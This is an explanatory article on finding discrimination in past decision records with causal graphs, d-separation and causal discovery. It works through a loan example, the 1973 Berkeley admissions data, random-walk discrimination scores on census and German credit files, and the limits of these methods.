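# Using causal graphs to find discrimination in datasets and to partition the data for preprocessing

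## Discrimination in records of past decisions, and what a causal graph is

Banks, employers and universities keep records of whom they accepted and whom they turned down. Many train statistical models on those records and use them to make or recommend new decisions. If the people who made the earlier decisions treated one group worse than another, the models will tend to repeat the pattern. Since the late 2000s, data mining researchers have developed methods to find and remove discrimination in such datasets. Some of these methods use causal graphs, which are diagrams of which attributes influence which others, to decide which comparisons between groups are evidence of discrimination and which are misleading.

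Preprocessing means removing discrimination from a dataset before training a model on it. The alternatives are to change the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a fairness constraint to its optimisation, or to adjust only the model's outputs.

### A gap in loan approvals

Zhang, Wu and Wu use a loan example with four attributes in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. A bank records each applicant's race, postcode and income, and whether it granted the loan. Race is the protected attribute, the one examined as a possible basis for unequal treatment. The decision is positive if the bank grants the loan and negative if it refuses.

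For example, suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups, A and B, apply to a bank that considers only income. The bank approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 |
| Low income | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 0 |
| All applicants | 56 of 100 (56%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 18 points |

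The risk difference is one group's positive-decision rate minus the other's. Dividing the records by the values of an attribute, here income, gives a partition, and each subgroup is a cell. The 18-point gap comes entirely from group B having fewer high earners, so the risk difference is zero in both cells.

We can't calculate whether that clears the bank, because it depends on whether using income is justified. Most people would accept that a lender may consider income, so Zhang and colleagues count the part of the gap that runs through income as explainable. If the rows were instead labelled "favoured postcode" and "other postcode", every number in the table would stay the same, but the bank would be refusing people because of where they live, in a city where race largely determines where people live. This is redlining, and a redlining attribute is any apparently neutral attribute whose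 use in the decision is judged unjustified.

The law makes the same distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means disadvantaging people through an apparently neutral attribute whose use is not justified. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) illustrates when such a use is justified with two job requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an American employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that did not call for literacy, which shut out most black applicants. A haulage firm that requires a truck-driving licence shuts out more women than men, but the requirement is justified because the firm needs people who can drive trucks.

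Audits of current systems still have this problem. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a metric comparing overall rates flags a gap even when it comes from a legitimate attribute that correlates with the group.

### Causation and thresholds in the law

A legal claim needs more than a gap in outcomes between groups. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, note that plaintiffs have to show a causal connection between the outcome and their protected status. This raises a counterfactual question about what would have happened to the same person as a member of the other group. Romei and Ruggieri cite an American employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), for nearly the same test, which also holds everything else about the employee fixed. The income-only bank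 in the table passes this test for every applicant, despite the 18-point gap. In a claim of indirect discrimination, the suspected cause is the rule, such as the diploma requirement, and much of the dispute is over whether the employer can justify it. In either kind of case, statistics can serve as prima facie evidence, which the defendant may then rebut.

How big a gap matters is less settled than the technical papers suggest. A threshold of 5 percentage points is common in this literature, and *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) attributes it to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. That attribution looks wrong, because section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* refers to a proportion of women that is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men and gives no percentage. Those words also apply only to indirect discrimination. The clause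 on direct discrimination, which the 2016 paper measures, sets no minimum size.

A difference of about 5 points appears in later case law. In *London Underground v Edwards* (1998), 95.2% of the women train operators and all of the men could comply with a new roster. According to Thompsons' *London Underground Limited v Edwards (No.2)*, a law firm's summary, that difference was enough in this case, but the Court of Appeal would not lay down a rule of thumb. O'Hanlon (1998), in *New roster created discrimination on sex ground*, reported that there were so few women that if one more had been unable to comply, the share who could not would have risen to about 10%. The gap was smaller in a dispute over police shifts, where 10 of 435 women and one of 2,581 men could not work the rota, a difference of 2.26 points according to Personnel Today's *Employers must ensure their employment practices can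 be justified*. The 5-point threshold is therefore best read as a convention among researchers.

Other jurisdictions have no better threshold. Romei and Ruggieri found no strict threshold in EU law. American regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for the protected group below 80% of the other group's rate is prima facie evidence of indirect discrimination. The invented bank fails this rule, since 38 is 68% of 56. But ratios and differences can give different results. Approval rates of 10% and 5% differ by 5 points, as do rates of 95% and 90%, but only the first pair breaks the four-fifths rule. Any fixed cut-off is also unreliable for small groups, because, as Ferrara warns, chance alone can produce large gaps in them.

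In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing the rules against indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact. The order did not repeal any statute, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims without the government's help under the employment title of the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly provided for them since 1991. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment, credit scoring and university admission, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the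 National Law Review's July article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each attribute and an arrow wherever one attribute directly causes another, and no route along the arrows ever returns to its starting point. The graph for the loan example has five arrows. Race points to postcode, income and loan, and postcode and income each point to loan. Three routes therefore lead from race to the decision:

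- race → loan, which carries direct discrimination
- race → postcode → loan, which carries redlining
- race → income → loan, which carries the explainable difference

An attribute in the middle of such a route, like income, is called a mediator. Zhang and colleagues measure each route's contribution separately, as a path-specific effect.

Missing arrows are the stronger commitments. The loan graph has no arrow between postcode and income, so whoever accepts it accepts that neither directly affects the other. The Markov condition turns this into something that data can contradict. It holds that each attribute, once its direct causes (its "parents") are known, is independent of every attribute that it does not itself influence, directly or through others. Among applicants of the same race, then, knowing the postcode should be no help in guessing the income. It follows that the probability of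 any combination of values is a product with one factor per attribute:

P(race, postcode, income, loan) = P(race) × P(postcode | race) × P(income | race) × P(loan | race, postcode, income)

If every attribute has two values, the factors contain 1 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 13 free numbers, compared with 15 for an unrestricted table of all sixteen combinations. The product form also makes some preprocessing methods possible, because an analyst can alter the loan factor, leave the others as they are, and generate a new dataset from the result.

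Association can travel along any path in the graph, even against the direction of an arrow. The d-separation rule determines which paths carry association once the analyst holds some attributes fixed. It depends on the middle node in each run of three consecutive nodes along a path.

In a chain such as race → income → loan, the first and last attributes are associated until the analyst holds the middle one fixed. The table of approvals shows such a chain, since the gap in approval rates between races is 18 points overall and zero within each income group.

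A fork has a common cause, or confounder, in the middle, such as race in postcode ← race → income. Suppose 70 of the 100 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B live north of the river, and the rest live south of it. Incomes are as before and, within each group, unrelated to address. In the north 51% of applicants have high incomes, compared with 39% in the south. Splitting the applicants by race removes the difference, because on both sides of the river 60% of group A and 30% of group B have high incomes.

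A collider, by contrast, blocks a path unless we condition on it. In postcode → loan ← income, two arrows meet at the loan, so the path carries no association until we condition on the loan. Suppose 100 applicants of one race include 25 for each combination of favoured or other postcode and high or low income, and a bank lends to anyone with a favoured postcode or a high income. Among all applicants, half of those in each postcode have high incomes. Among the 75 who got loans, 25 of the 50 in the favoured postcode have high incomes, compared with all 25 in the other, because nobody there got a loan without one. Looking only at successful applicants creates a 50-point gap in the share with high incomes, even though postcode and income are unrelated among all applicants. Conditioning on a consequence of the loan, such as a later default, can have a similar effect.

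A set of attributes blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle attribute is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor any attribute it influences is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two attributes, it d-separates them. The Markov condition then implies that the two attributes are independent among records that share the same values for every attribute in the set.

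For the loan data, this gives a test of direct discrimination. If the arrow from race to loan is deleted, postcode and income together block every remaining path between them. So if approval rates still differ by race among people with the same postcode and income, the difference must come from the deleted arrow. Zhang and colleagues' 2016 paper generalises this to what it calls block sets. The conclusion depends on the graph being right. If inherited savings, which the bank saw but did not record, affect both income and the loan, then income is a collider on the path race → income ← savings → loan, and holding it fixed opens that path. The gap in approval rates within each group would then mix direct discrimination with differences in savings, and partitioning more finely by income would not remove the problem.

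### Learning the graph from data

An analyst can draw the graph from knowledge of how the decisions were made, or use an algorithm to infer it from the data, which is called causal discovery. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues used the PC algorithm, a standard method named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The loan data are small enough to work through the algorithm by hand.

The algorithm begins with an undirected line between every pair of attributes, six lines in all. It tests each pair for independence, first in the whole dataset, then with one neighbouring attribute held fixed, then with two, and deletes a line as soon as a test finds the pair independent. Postcode and income are associated in the whole dataset but independent within each race, so the algorithm deletes their line and records that race separated them. The other five lines remain after all the tests.

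Directions come mostly from colliders. Postcode and income no longer share a line, but each still has a line to race and to loan. They became independent when race was held fixed, so race is not a collider between them. Loan must be a collider, because the path through it was blocked without holding loan fixed. This gives postcode → loan ← income. The line between race and loan must then point at loan. If it pointed at race, postcode and income would also have to point at race to avoid a cycle, and that would make race a collider between them, which the tests have ruled out.

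Three graphs remain possible: race may cause both postcode and income; postcode may cause race, which in turn causes income; or income may cause race, which in turn causes postcode. All three imply exactly the same independences, just as A → B → C and C → B → A do in Bonchi and colleagues' example. They cannot be distinguished with more data of this kind, so the algorithm returns the whole set as one graph with some lines left undirected.

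Even that depends on strong assumptions. The dataset must include every common cause of any two recorded attributes. If unrecorded family wealth affects both postcode and income, the two stay associated within each race, and the algorithm keeps a line between them even if neither directly causes the other. The data must also be faithful to the graph, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure, not from effects that happen to cancel. For example, a bank might give group B a bonus that exactly offsets what the group loses through postcode and income. Race and loan would then be independent overall, and the algorithm would delete the line between them in the first round, even though the bank uses race in every decision.

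The independence tests must also be reliable, but they become less so with each attribute held fixed, because the records are split into smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues give the worst-case number of tests as n²(n − 1)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! for n attributes with at most k neighbours each, which is 4,050 for ten attributes with at most three neighbours each. With that many tests, some will give wrong results, and deleting a line by mistake changes which tests are run later.

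An analyst can add knowledge from outside the data by sorting the attributes into temporal tiers and forbidding arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In Bonchi and colleagues' example, low income cannot cause a person to be female, because sex is settled long before income. Putting race alone in the earliest tier of the loan data rules out the two graphs in which postcode or income causes race, leaving only the graph that Zhang and colleagues drew. However, the tiers cannot direct lines between attributes in the same tier or restore a line that a faulty test has removed. Different discovery algorithms can also return different graphs from the same records.

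## Berkeley graduate admissions, 1973: comparing within departments

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to its 101 graduate departments. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked for the departments responsible for this gap and found too few to account for it. Later accounts, including Bonchi and colleagues', say that the university was sued, but the 1975 article mentions only allegations of bias.

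The article does not list admissions by department. Most later work uses figures that cover only the six largest departments, labelled A to F, and are apparently the only ones ever made public, according to *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015).

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Risk difference (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | −20.3 points |
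| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | −5.0 |
| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | +2.9 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | −1.8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | +3.8 |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | −1.1 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | +14.2 |

Sources differ on one of these counts. Bonchi and colleagues, who computed random-walk scores from these data, print 313 admitted men in department B, not 353. Only 353 fits the total of 1,198 admitted men in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the manual page for the dataset in the statistical software R. It also fits the 63% admission rate for men in B given in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, an extract from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998). The wrong number may be a copying error, since department A rejected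 313 men. Using it would widen the gap in B from 5 points to 12.

Men had a higher admission rate overall, but women had a higher rate in four of the six departments. This happened because men applied more often to the departments that admitted a larger share of applicants. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants and received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. The other four admitted between 6% and 35%. Freedman and colleagues averaged the department rates for each sex, weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

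### What the 1975 article concluded

Bickel and colleagues had data for the whole campus. If men and women had had equal chances overall, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women than it did. They then tested each of 85 departments, leaving out those with no women applicants or no refusals. Four had a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had a statistically significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. Chance alone would produce a few such results in 85 tests.

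They also calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at its overall rate. These numbers added up to about 1,433, but the departments actually admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. A surplus that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. In the four previous years, the same calculation gave differences of at most 25 women either way, all consistent with chance.

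"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" concluded that the admissions committees "seem quite fair on the whole" and that the overall gap between men's and women's admission rates came from earlier in the educational system. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. Departments that required more mathematics were easier to get into, and fewer women had the preparation to apply to them.

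The analysis assumed, without testing, that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified. The paper also warned that a campus-wide total can hide opposite biases that cancel out and cannot rule out individual cases of prejudice.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. An analyst first names an explanatory attribute, one that may legitimately account for differences in decisions. Here it is the department. The formula then estimates the gap that would remain if each department treated both sexes alike, and counts the rest as discrimination:

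explained = Σ [P(department | man) − P(department | woman)] × P*(department)

unexplained = overall risk difference − explained

P*(department) is the admission rate the department would have had without discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues set it halfway between the rates for men and women because they model a biased decision-maker as adding a fixed bonus to every man's score and subtracting the same amount from every woman's.

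Using the department's actual overall rate instead of the halfway rate can preserve some of the discrimination. In one of the paper's invented examples, a medical programme accepts 15% of 800 women and 25% of 200 men. Its overall rate is 17%, and the rate halfway between those for women and men is 20%. Using 17% would make the programme look more selective merely because most of its applicants were women, who faced discrimination.

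The halfway rates run from 72.2% in department A to 6.5% in department F. If every department had used them for both sexes, 48.1% of the men and 30.3% of the women would have got in, so the explained part of the gap is 17.8 points. The actual gap was 14.2 points, which leaves an unexplained part of −3.6 points, in favour of women.

The formula can be rearranged to show that the unexplained part, −3.6 points, is a weighted average of the six gaps in the table. Each department's weight is the average of its share of the men's applications and its share of the women's. Department A contributes −3.7 points, and the other five almost cancel out. The apparent advantage for women therefore comes almost entirely from Department A, which had 108 women applicants. A gap as large as the one in A would arise by chance only about three times in 100,000, but it is poor evidence about how the other departments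 behaved.

### Two ways to repair the data

Žliobaitė and colleagues also proposed two preprocessing methods that remove the unexplained part. Deleting the protected attribute does not work. In one simulation of 20,000 applicants, two programmes had the same admission standard and a bias against women. A decision tree trained without the applicants' sex still discriminated when sex and programme were strongly related, because it used the programme as a stand-in for sex.

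The first method, local massaging, changes some of the recorded decisions:

1. Divide the records by the explanatory attribute, so that each department is a cell.
2. Calculate the halfway rate for each cell.
3. In each cell, train a model that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of admission.
4. For each sex, multiply the number of applicants by the distance between their actual rate and the halfway rate. This gives the number of decisions to change.
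5. Change that many decisions, starting with the applicants closest to the borderline.

In department A, this means changing 84 men from refused to admitted and 11 women from admitted to refused. The admission rates become 596 of 825 for men and 78 of 108 for women, both 72.2%. The method starts with applicants near the borderline because, in the paper's model of bias, a fixed bonus or penalty changes the outcome only for them.

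Local preferential sampling uses the same cells, rates and rankings, but it deletes and duplicates records instead of changing decisions. For the men in department A, it deletes narrowly refused applicants and duplicates narrowly admitted ones. For the women, it does the reverse. The published pseudocode deletes half as many records as massaging would relabel and duplicates the same number, which closes only half of the gap. Bringing both admission rates in department A to 72.2% takes 84 deletions and 84 duplications among the men, and 11 of each among the women.

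Older, global versions of these methods equalise the overall rates. For Berkeley, global massaging would relabel about 155 refused women as admitted and 155 admitted men as refused, even though women already did slightly better within departments. Žliobaitė and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in US census records, where the global methods produced reverse discrimination if marital status was treated as a legitimate explanation for income.

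The local methods also have problems. The public Berkeley table has no grades or test scores, so there is nothing to rank the applicants by. At the halfway rates, department A would have admitted 674 people instead of 601. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that keeping the number of places fixed may be more reasonable for universities.

A more serious problem is that the analyst has to choose the explanatory attribute, and the formula can be applied with almost any attribute. The method leaves that choice to the law or to experts. Zhang and colleagues objected that it cannot determine whether a given partition is meaningful or handle several meaningful partitions at once.

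### What a comparison within departments measures

The usual causal graph for Berkeley has three arrows, which form two routes from sex to the decision:

- sex → department → admission
- sex → admission

Department is a mediator, so if the graph is complete, comparing men and women within departments tests for direct discrimination. Dividing the data by postcode and income did the same in the loan example.

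The test does not show whether the first route is fair. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women's education and socialisation steered them towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. A university that gave those fields too few places, or whose engineering departments discouraged women from applying, could pass the test in every department. Calling the 17.8 points "explained" assumes that choice of department is a legitimate reason for the gap. That assumption needs justifying, as the bank's use of income did in the loan example.

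Software can find the reversal without being told to look at departments. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) presents HypDB, a system that checks database queries that compare group averages. HypDB uses independence tests to look for attributes that influence either the grouping or the outcome, without learning the whole causal graph. It then checks whether those attributes are distributed differently in the two groups, ranks them by how much of the imbalance they account for, and rewrites the query. The new query compares the groups within each combination of attribute values and takes a weighted average, leaving out combinations that occur in only one group.

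On the Berkeley data, the original query gave admission rates of 46% for men and 30% for women. HypDB identified department as the source of the imbalance, and the rewritten query gave 27% for men and 32% for women. FairTest, an earlier tool, had found no significant association between sex and admission after conditioning on department, whereas HypDB found a significant one in women's favour. Freedman and colleagues' adjusted rates, 39% for men and 43% for women, also favour women but are higher. HypDB's copy of the data has 4,428 rows, 98 fewer than the standard copy.

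Salimi and colleagues describe the discovery as completely automatic, but the causal graph here cannot be learned from the data alone. HypDB's method for identifying an attribute's direct causes requires each of those causes to be unlinked to at least one of the others. In the Berkeley graph, admission has only two causes, sex and department, and they are linked to each other. We know from how universities work that department comes before admission. Salimi and colleagues also caution against a causal reading of their result, because the data may lack important attributes such as applicants' qualifications.

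The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that equal admission rates could be a sign of discrimination. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, a fair committee would have admitted a larger share of them.

### Kruskal's objection

The statistician William Kruskal raised a related problem in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. Comparing within departments can give the wrong answer if something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. This can happen even if residence is unrelated to sex (Kruskal's argument is described in Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed the argument using causal graphs.

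Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each group lives in the state. Both departments prefer state residents. Both also discriminate against women, admitting them at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men with the same residency status.

| | Department 1, men | Department 1, women | Department 2, men | Department 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
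| Residents | 81 of 90 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Non-residents | 24 of 60 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 105 of 150 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

An analyst who does not know where the applicants live sees only the bottom row. Overall, the university admits 60% of men and 40% of women, but the gap disappears within each department, much as it did at Berkeley. The analyst would conclude that the departments are fair, although both discriminate against every group of women.

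This happens because holding department fixed opens the path sex → department ← residence → admission, as holding income fixed did in the example of inherited savings. Among applicants to department 1, 80% of the women but only 60% of the men are residents, and that advantage exactly offsets the discrimination. If both departments stopped discriminating and admitted women at the same rates as men with the same residence status, women would appear to be favoured by 10 points in each. The small advantages for women in the real table might therefore reflect fair treatment, favouritism or discrimination against them.

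Pearl's remedy is to ask instead what would happen if we assigned people to a department and then changed only their sex. In the example, the answer is a 10-point disadvantage for women. An analyst who knew the applicants' residence could find it by dividing the records by both department and residence. Without that information, the data may be consistent with many answers.

Bhadane and colleagues worked out how much the Berkeley data can settle if a hidden cause of department and admission may exist. They still assumed that no hidden cause affects sex as well. If there were no direct arrow from sex to admission, the data would have to satisfy this condition for every department:

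max P(applied there and admitted | sex) + max P(applied there and refused | sex) ≤ 1

Each maximum is the larger of the values for men and women. A sum above 1 would show that sex directly affected admission, whatever the hidden cause was. The largest sum in the Berkeley table is 0.32, far below that limit. It is for department C, where 11.0% of all the women applied and were admitted and 21.3% applied and were rejected. To allow for sampling error, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none broke the condition. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

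The same approach puts limits on the direct effect. For department A, being a woman could change the chance of admission by anywhere from −84 to +80 percentage points. The range is so wide because only 31% of the men and 6% of the women applied to department A, and the table cannot show how the others would have fared there. Better records could narrow this range. Bickel and colleagues considered comparing applicants' qualifications using test scores and undergraduate grades, but decided that the practical difficulties were too great.

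## German credit and US census income records: scores from a learned causal network

The Berkeley table has three attributes, so an analyst can draw its causal graph by hand, but credit and census files have dozens. Bonchi and colleagues developed a way to learn a causal network from such files and use it to give any group a discrimination score. They described the method in 2015 and published a longer version of the paper in 2017.

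### Building the network

In the graphs so far, each node was an attribute, such as sex. Here each node is one value of an attribute, such as "sex = female", which a record either has or lacks. The definition of a cause comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. He called one event a prima facie cause of another if it happens first and makes the other more likely. Bonchi and colleagues call the result a Suppes-Bayes causal network and build it in four steps:

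1. The analyst sorts the attributes into temporal tiers. For US census records, the first tier holds age, race, sex and native country. Education, marital status and family relationship come next, then occupation and type of employer, and finally income. The algorithm allows an arrow from any value to any value in the same tier or a later one.
2. It rules out an arrow from u to v unless P(v | u) > P(v | not u).
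3. Starting from an empty network, it adds or removes one permitted arrow at a time and keeps each change that improves the Bayesian information criterion. With s records, this is the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the network fits the data) minus (log s)/2 for each probability the network has to estimate.
4. It gives each remaining arrow the weight W(u, v) = P(v | u) − P(v | not u).

The third step is meant to separate causes from correlates. At the income-only bank in the loan example, belonging to group B raises the chance of refusal from 44% to 62%, so an arrow from race to refusal passes the second step. But once the network has an arrow from low income to refusal, adding one from race doesn't improve the fit, so the penalty keeps the race arrow out.

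### Scores from random walks

To score a group, Bonchi and colleagues start at its node and follow arrows at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. A walk ends when it reaches either decision, and a walk that hits a dead end starts again. The discrimination score is the share of walks that end at the negative decision:

ds⁻(v) = walks from v that reach the negative decision first ÷ all walks from v

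Scores are meant to range from 0, the strongest favouritism, to 1, the strongest discrimination. To look for indirect discrimination, the analyst starts from an apparently neutral value, such as a postcode. The explainable share is the fraction of negative walks that pass through a value the analyst considers justified to use, such as low income.

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and gives group B a 25-point advantage at every income level.

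| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 420 of 600 (70%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Low income | 80 of 400 (20%) | 315 of 700 (45%) |
| All applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Walks from "race = B" can reach three other nodes, along these arrows:

- race = B → income = low, with weight 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30
- race = B → loan = granted, with weight 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10
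- income = low → loan = refused, with weight 0.64 − 0.22 = 0.42

Three-quarters of the walks (0.30 ÷ 0.40) go to low income, and from there they can only go to refusal. Group B's discrimination score is therefore 0.75, although the bank favours the group at both income levels and overall. The explainable share is 1 because every walk to refusal passes through low income. An analyst who accepts income as a justified criterion would rightly conclude that the bank does not discriminate against group B, but would not learn of the 25-point advantage.

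The weights cause this in two ways. The direct arrow from race to the loan carries the overall risk difference of 10 points, not the 25-point effect of race among people with the same income. The 0.42 also has no effect on the result, because every walk that reaches a node with only one outgoing arrow follows that arrow, however weak it is.

To score a person or subgroup with several values at once, such as young and female, Bonchi and colleagues use personalised PageRank, a variant of a method for ranking web pages. The walk repeatedly jumps back to one of the starting values, chosen with equal probability, and a node's PageRank is the share of time the walk spends at that node. The score is the negative decision's PageRank divided by the sum of the two decisions' PageRanks. Longer routes count for less because the walk may jump back before finishing them. If the walk in the example has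 an 85% chance of continuing at each step, group B's score falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

### Results on census and credit records

Bonchi and colleagues tried the method on the Berkeley table and three other datasets. Adult and census-income are extracts from US census records, in which an income above $50,000 counts as the positive decision. German credit describes bank customers and labels each a good or bad credit risk.

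| Dataset | Records | Nodes | Arrows | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 92 | 230 | Unmarried 1; young 0.995; black 0.994; female 0.98 | Husband 0; male 0; from India 0.002; old 0.018 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 73 | 102 | Three ranges of length of residence 1; over 52 0.86; single man 0.79 | Unskilled resident 0; married or widowed man 0.12; 30 or under 0.19; divorced, separated or married woman 0.29 |
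| Census-income | 299,285 | 386 | 1,426 | Under one year old 0.71; not in the labour force 0.59 | Doctorate 0; sales occupation 0; Asian or Pacific Islander 0 |

A group can score near 1 even when the income gap is small, because a value that makes a high income less likely can have a direct arrow only to low income. In Adult, 87.9% of black people and 74.8% of everyone else had low incomes, a gap of 13 points, yet the score for black people is almost the maximum. Bonchi and colleagues nevertheless present the near-binary scores in Adult as a very clear signal of discrimination and favouritism.

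Other scores are hard to interpret as discrimination. Babies are the highest-scoring group in census-income. In German credit, the three ranges of length of residence that score 1 have the maximum discrimination score. The dataset codes length of residence in whole numbers from 1 to 4, so these ranges cover every customer, although 70% of customers are good risks.

The explainable shares depend on what the analyst accepts as justified. In Adult, 31% of the negative walks from "female" pass through "other service" occupations, and 59% of the positive walks from "male" pass through executive or managerial jobs. If employers steered women away from management, that difference in occupation would itself be partly a result of discrimination.

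Bonchi and colleagues compared their results with methods that search the data for rules, such as "if black, then low income", and measure each rule's effect. They point out that these methods miss discrimination against black people in Adult if the analyst ignores rules that cover less than 10% of the records, because black people make up only 9.6% of the file. This is a problem with the threshold, and a simple comparison of rates would reveal the 13-point gap without a causal network.

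At Berkeley, the learned network has no direct arrow from "female" to rejection. Every walk between them passes through department C, D, E or F, so the explainable share is 1. This agrees with the comparison within departments, but the method could not have found women's advantage in department A. Women's overall admission rate was lower than men's, so the second step rules out an arrow from "female" to admission before the algorithm accounts for departments. The walks are also a poor measure of how much each department matters. With the weights in Bonchi and colleagues' 2017 version, 46% of women's walks go through department C and 10% through F, yet the arrow to rejection is almost ten times as strong from F (0.378) as from C (0.039).

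### What the German credit data record

The other main comparison with the rule-based methods concerns foreign workers. According to Bonchi and colleagues' table, about 31% of foreign workers were bad risks, compared with 6% of other customers. This gap is strong evidence of discrimination under the rule-based methods. The causal network has no links to "foreign worker", which Bonchi and colleagues consider the better result because nearly everyone in the file is a foreign worker.

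The missing arrow could simply reflect the small number of customers who are not foreign workers, which the table gives as 32. The counts are unreliable, because the table's 298 bad and 667 good risks among foreign workers add up to 965, but the table gives their total as 968 and the text gives 963.

Both methods relied on miscoded data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, reports that the popular release reverses the coding of foreign workers. Fewer than 5% of the customers were foreign workers, and they had the better record, so the gap that looked like discrimination against them was in their favour.

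No one can recover the customers' sex either. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that single men share a code with women who were not single. The scores for single men and for women in the table above therefore do not describe those groups.

The largest problem is the outcome label, which records whether customers kept to their loan contracts. The file covers loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, so it leaves out people whom the bank refused. The sample also has a much higher share of bad loans than the bank had. The score of 0.86 for customers over 52 may reflect repayment in this sample, but it isn't evidence of how the bank treated older applicants.

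### An earlier method whose arrows need not be causal

Mancuhan and Clifton had already recognised this problem with the outcome in *Combating discrimination using Bayesian networks* (2014). They used German credit as a control. A sound method should find little discrimination in it, because everyone in the dataset had received credit and the label was fairly objective.

Their method learns a Bayesian network, which looks like a causal graph but only has to represent the probabilities correctly. The search begins with an arrow from the decision to every other attribute, so in the census data income points to sex, even though income does not cause a person's sex.

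They then make a second network without the protected attribute and its neighbours in the graph, which they treat as redlining attributes. For each person, they compare the two networks' probabilities for the unfavourable outcome:

belift = P(outcome | all attributes) ÷ P(outcome | remaining attributes)

The method flags a person if the ratio is above 1 and including the removed attributes moves the probability across 50%, which changes the predicted decision. Looking for discrimination against women, Mancuhan and Clifton flagged 10 of 1,000 people in German credit, with a median ratio of 1.65. In US census records they flagged 688 of 16,281, with a median of 2.02 and a maximum of 20.2. They took the difference between the datasets as support for the method, but this comparison is weaker than they thought because they relied on an attribute from which sex cannot be recovered.

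Treating every neighbour as a redlining attribute is also questionable. Occupation is a neighbour of sex in the census network, so the method removes it even if differences in pay between occupations are justified. Mancuhan and Clifton aimed to measure total discrimination and left separating out the explainable differences to future work.

They also used the method for preprocessing. They reversed the outcome for each flagged person, removed sex from the original network and re-estimated its probabilities. This cut the number of flagged people in the new predictions by about 75%, while accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.0%. However, they used the same ratio to choose which outcomes to change and to measure the improvement, so the test can't show whether the method flagged the right people. Bonchi and colleagues left this method out of their comparison, citing problems with repeatability.

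### How far the learned arrows are causal

The temporal tiers at least rule out an arrow from income to sex. But one value can raise the probability of another without causing it, as Bonchi and colleagues accept. As with the PC algorithm, an unrecorded common cause can leave an arrow between two values that do not affect each other. A cause can also fail to raise the overall probability of its effect. At Berkeley, women could have had a real advantage in admissions despite a lower overall admission rate than men. The test also can't determine the direction of arrows within a tier, because it is symmetrical. If being married raises the probability of having a degree, then having a degree raises the probability of being married.

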